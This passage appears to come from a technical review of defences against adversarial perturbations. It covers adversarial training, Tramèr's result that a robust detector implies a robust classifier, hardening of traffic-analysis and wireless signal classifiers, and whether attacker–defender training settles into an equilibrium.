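Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the defender uses the perturbations found by an attack instead. Training against a weak attack produces a classifier that resists only weak attacks. A generator can produce a new perturbation in a single pass, but it has to be retrained as the classifier improves, or its perturbations will target an outdated version of the classifier.

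Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that had held up over time. The best adversarially trained classifier at that time, trained without additional data, correctly classified about 79% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on perturbed versions of the training images, so the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data rather than computing power.

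In network traffic, the defender is the observer and the attacker is the relay that perturbs the traffic. Nasr and colleagues argue that if there were only a few possible perturbations, an observer could learn to ignore them. They generated 5,000 perturbations for their flow-correlation attack and found that these were different but had similar effects. They then designed a countermeasure for an observer who knows the generator's objective and parameters but not whether it aims for a particular wrong answer. After one pass through the ordinary training data, the observer generates perturbations for every combination of targets, adds the perturbed traffic to the dataset and trains on the expanded dataset.

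The table gives the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting, a website-fingerprinting network, and the true positive rate of the flow-correlation network DeepCorr at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Network and perturbation | No attack | Attack, no defence | Standard adversarial training | Tailored countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting, 20 extra packets | 92% | 60% | 84% | 84% |
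| Deep Fingerprinting, 100 extra packets | 92% | 28% | 48% | 60% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 500 extra packets | 92% | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepCorr, 10 ms of jitter | 79% | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| DeepCorr, 50 ms of jitter | 79% | 21% | 25% | 32% |
| DeepCorr, 100 ms of jitter | 79% | 13% | 18% | 23% |

The countermeasure recovered most of the lost performance against the weakest perturbations, but only about a fifth against 500 extra packets or 50 milliseconds of jitter. Two other defences borrowed from image classification hardly helped and sometimes made the network worse; one reduced accuracy under 500 extra packets from 8% to 2%.

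The countermeasure increased training time by orders of magnitude, which Nasr and colleagues say makes it impractical for larger models. Their tables don't show whether hardening made the networks less accurate on unperturbed traffic.

Bahramali and colleagues tried much the same training on their radio systems, using a structure-aware defender. It worked against a fixed perturbation, which the network could learn. Against the generator, the block error rate of the wireless autoencoder still rose by up to four orders of magnitude at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −6 dB. An increase that large is possible only where the error rate without the attack was at most one in 10,000. The bit error rate of the OFDM receiver rose ninefold. They attribute these results to the generator having too many possible perturbations for the network to learn them all.

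They also tested randomised smoothing, in which the classifier trains on noisy signals, labels several noisy copies of each received signal, and outputs no label if those labels don't agree clearly enough. In the best setting, it labelled 50% of the attacked signals and was right on 90% of those. It therefore labelled 45% of the attacked signals correctly, which is not clearly more than the undefended classifier did. Smoothing does show the operator which labels to distrust, but a communication system that has to decode every message can't discard half of them.

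In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, the defender trains its own channel-aware generator, with a different architecture from the attacker's, and adds its perturbations to the classifier's training data. This improved the classifier's performance against every attack tested, including the channel-aware one. Training on simple gradient-based perturbations, or on perturbations from the generator of Bahramali and colleagues, gave little protection against the channel-aware attack.

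However, the gradient-based training perturbations had not passed through a simulated channel, so the benefit may come from training on many different channels rather than from the generator or its discriminators. A defender could check this by sending ordinary gradient-based perturbations through random channels and training the classifier on the results. The paper does not say whether the attacker trained a new generator against the hardened classifier. It states that the classifier still handles clean signals well, but gives no figure.

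Smoothing with Gaussian noise helped in the same experiments, and with the right settings it raised accuracy at every perturbation strength. But according to the paper, to choose those settings the receiver has to know the current channel between the attacker and itself, and it normally doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 transformer combines a hardened classifier with a trained detector, but about a third of the stronger perturbations still got past it.

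### A good detector implies a good classifier

Rejecting a perturbed input looks much easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. In his theorem, a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean input $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same input up to distance $\epsilon/2$:

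1. Run the detector on the received input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives there.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds some other input $x'$, then $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$ and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any label it gives to $x'$ is correct.

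Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input within $\epsilon/2$ of an input that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean inputs that are close to a boundary between labels.

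The search in the second step is generally infeasible for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the constructed classifier needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data rather than computing power appears to limit robust classification, so a detector that works at distance $\epsilon$ should surprise people about as much as a classifier that works at $\epsilon/2$.

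He applied this check to 14 published detectors. From each paper's false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of perturbed inputs missed) and ordinary classification error, he computed a lower bound on the claimed robustness:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\geq 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}-\text{classification error}$$

One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% against perturbations of length 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at length 2. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than the best of the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, so inflated detection rates are a more likely explanation than 12 unnoticed advances.

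A claim can pass the check and still be false. Roth and colleagues' claim for their noise-response test was one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of at least 66% against 79% for the best classifier. But Hosseini and colleagues reduced the test's detection rate to 2.2%.

The hardened detector of Metzen and colleagues also passes, because its reported accuracy is modest. An accuracy of 70% on a balanced test means that its false positive and false negative rates add up to 60%. Combined with the classifier's error of 8.7%, this gives a bound of 31% on robust accuracy against changes of a single brightness level. The adversarially trained classifier from 2021 was right 79% of the time against changes of four levels. The bound may be pessimistic, and the classifier is four years newer, but the gap suggests a defender could gain more from hardening the classifier than from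 adding that detector.

The factor of two matches the results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven. A certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against changes of 4 brightness levels, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes twice the size, at 8 levels.

The theorem also extends some limits on classifiers to detectors. On certain tasks, for example, any classifier that is accurate on clean inputs must have a high error rate against perturbations of size $\epsilon$. An equally accurate detector must then have at least as high an error rate at size $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr writes $\epsilon/2$ instead of $2\epsilon$, which does not follow from the theorem.) On such tasks, a reject option does not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness.

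In radio, halving a perturbation's length cuts its power to a quarter, a drop of 6 dB. A detector robust against every perturbation at −10 dB relative to the signal therefore implies a classifier robust at −16 dB. Recognising only one generator's output is a much weaker property, so a detector could do it well without implying a classifier with record robustness. The comparison also doesn't apply in practice to batch tests such as USAD, because they don't accept or reject individual inputs.

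### Whether the contest settles

When both sides keep training, they might reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own method. The attacker then couldn't cause more errors without being caught more often, and the defender couldn't catch more attacks without raising more false alarms. The equilibrium of an ordinary GAN wouldn't suit an attacker, because perturbations that are exactly like noise cause few errors.

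Such an equilibrium may require both sides to act at random. Suppose a receiver has time for only one test per signal, and the attacker can choose between a perturbation that distorts the spectrum and one that raises the signal's peaks. The detection rates are:

| Receiver's test | Perturbation that distorts the spectrum | Perturbation that raises the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 80% | 10% |
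| Peak-to-average power | 10% | 80% |

If the receiver always tests the spectrum, the attacker switches to the peaks. The receiver then switches its test, the attacker switches back, and the cycle never ends. The receiver can instead pick a test at random for each signal, which catches 45% of attacks whatever the attacker does. It can't improve on 45% if the attacker also picks at random.

Training in small steps can cycle too. Let $a$ describe how far a perturbation's power leans towards high frequencies, with negative values for low ones, and let $d$ describe how strongly the detector treats high frequencies as suspicious. Suppose the detector adjusts $d$ to increase the product $ad$, and the generator adjusts $a$ to reduce it. With a step size $\eta$, one round of alternating training is

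$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\eta d,\qquad d_{\text{new}}=d+\eta a_{\text{new}}$$

The equilibrium is at $a=d=0$, but training that starts anywhere else never reaches it. Starting from $a=1$ and $d=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the perturbation leans towards low frequencies after about 31 rounds and is almost back where it started after 63. If both sides update simultaneously, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% every round.

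Real networks need not cycle like this. Metzen and colleagues feared such a cycle but did not observe one, perhaps because they trained against a range of attacks at once. Keeping old perturbations in the training data also helps, since the attacker gains less by returning to perturbations the detector still recognises. But stable training shows only that the detector has settled against the attack used in training, and a different attack may still defeat it.

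In practice, whoever moves last has the advantage. In the example with two tests, the detection rate is 10% if the attacker responds to a known test and 80% if the receiver responds to a known perturbation. A company that releases an image classifier with a fixed detector lets the attacker move last and take as long as necessary.

An observer of network traffic can often respond last by visiting websites through a relay that perturbs traffic, recording the perturbed traffic and training on it. *SCSM*, from 2026, assumes an observer with such recordings.

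Retraining may or may not protect radio receivers. In the 2025 *Stealth Signals* experiment, receivers that retrained on recent transmissions became only slightly more likely to treat them as suspicious. A constant jammer gives a receiver plenty of examples to learn from, if the receiver detects the attack and can separate the perturbation from the signal, for instance by using pilot signals. An attacker who perturbs a few important signals and then switches to a newly trained generator leaves the receiver with very few examples to train on.
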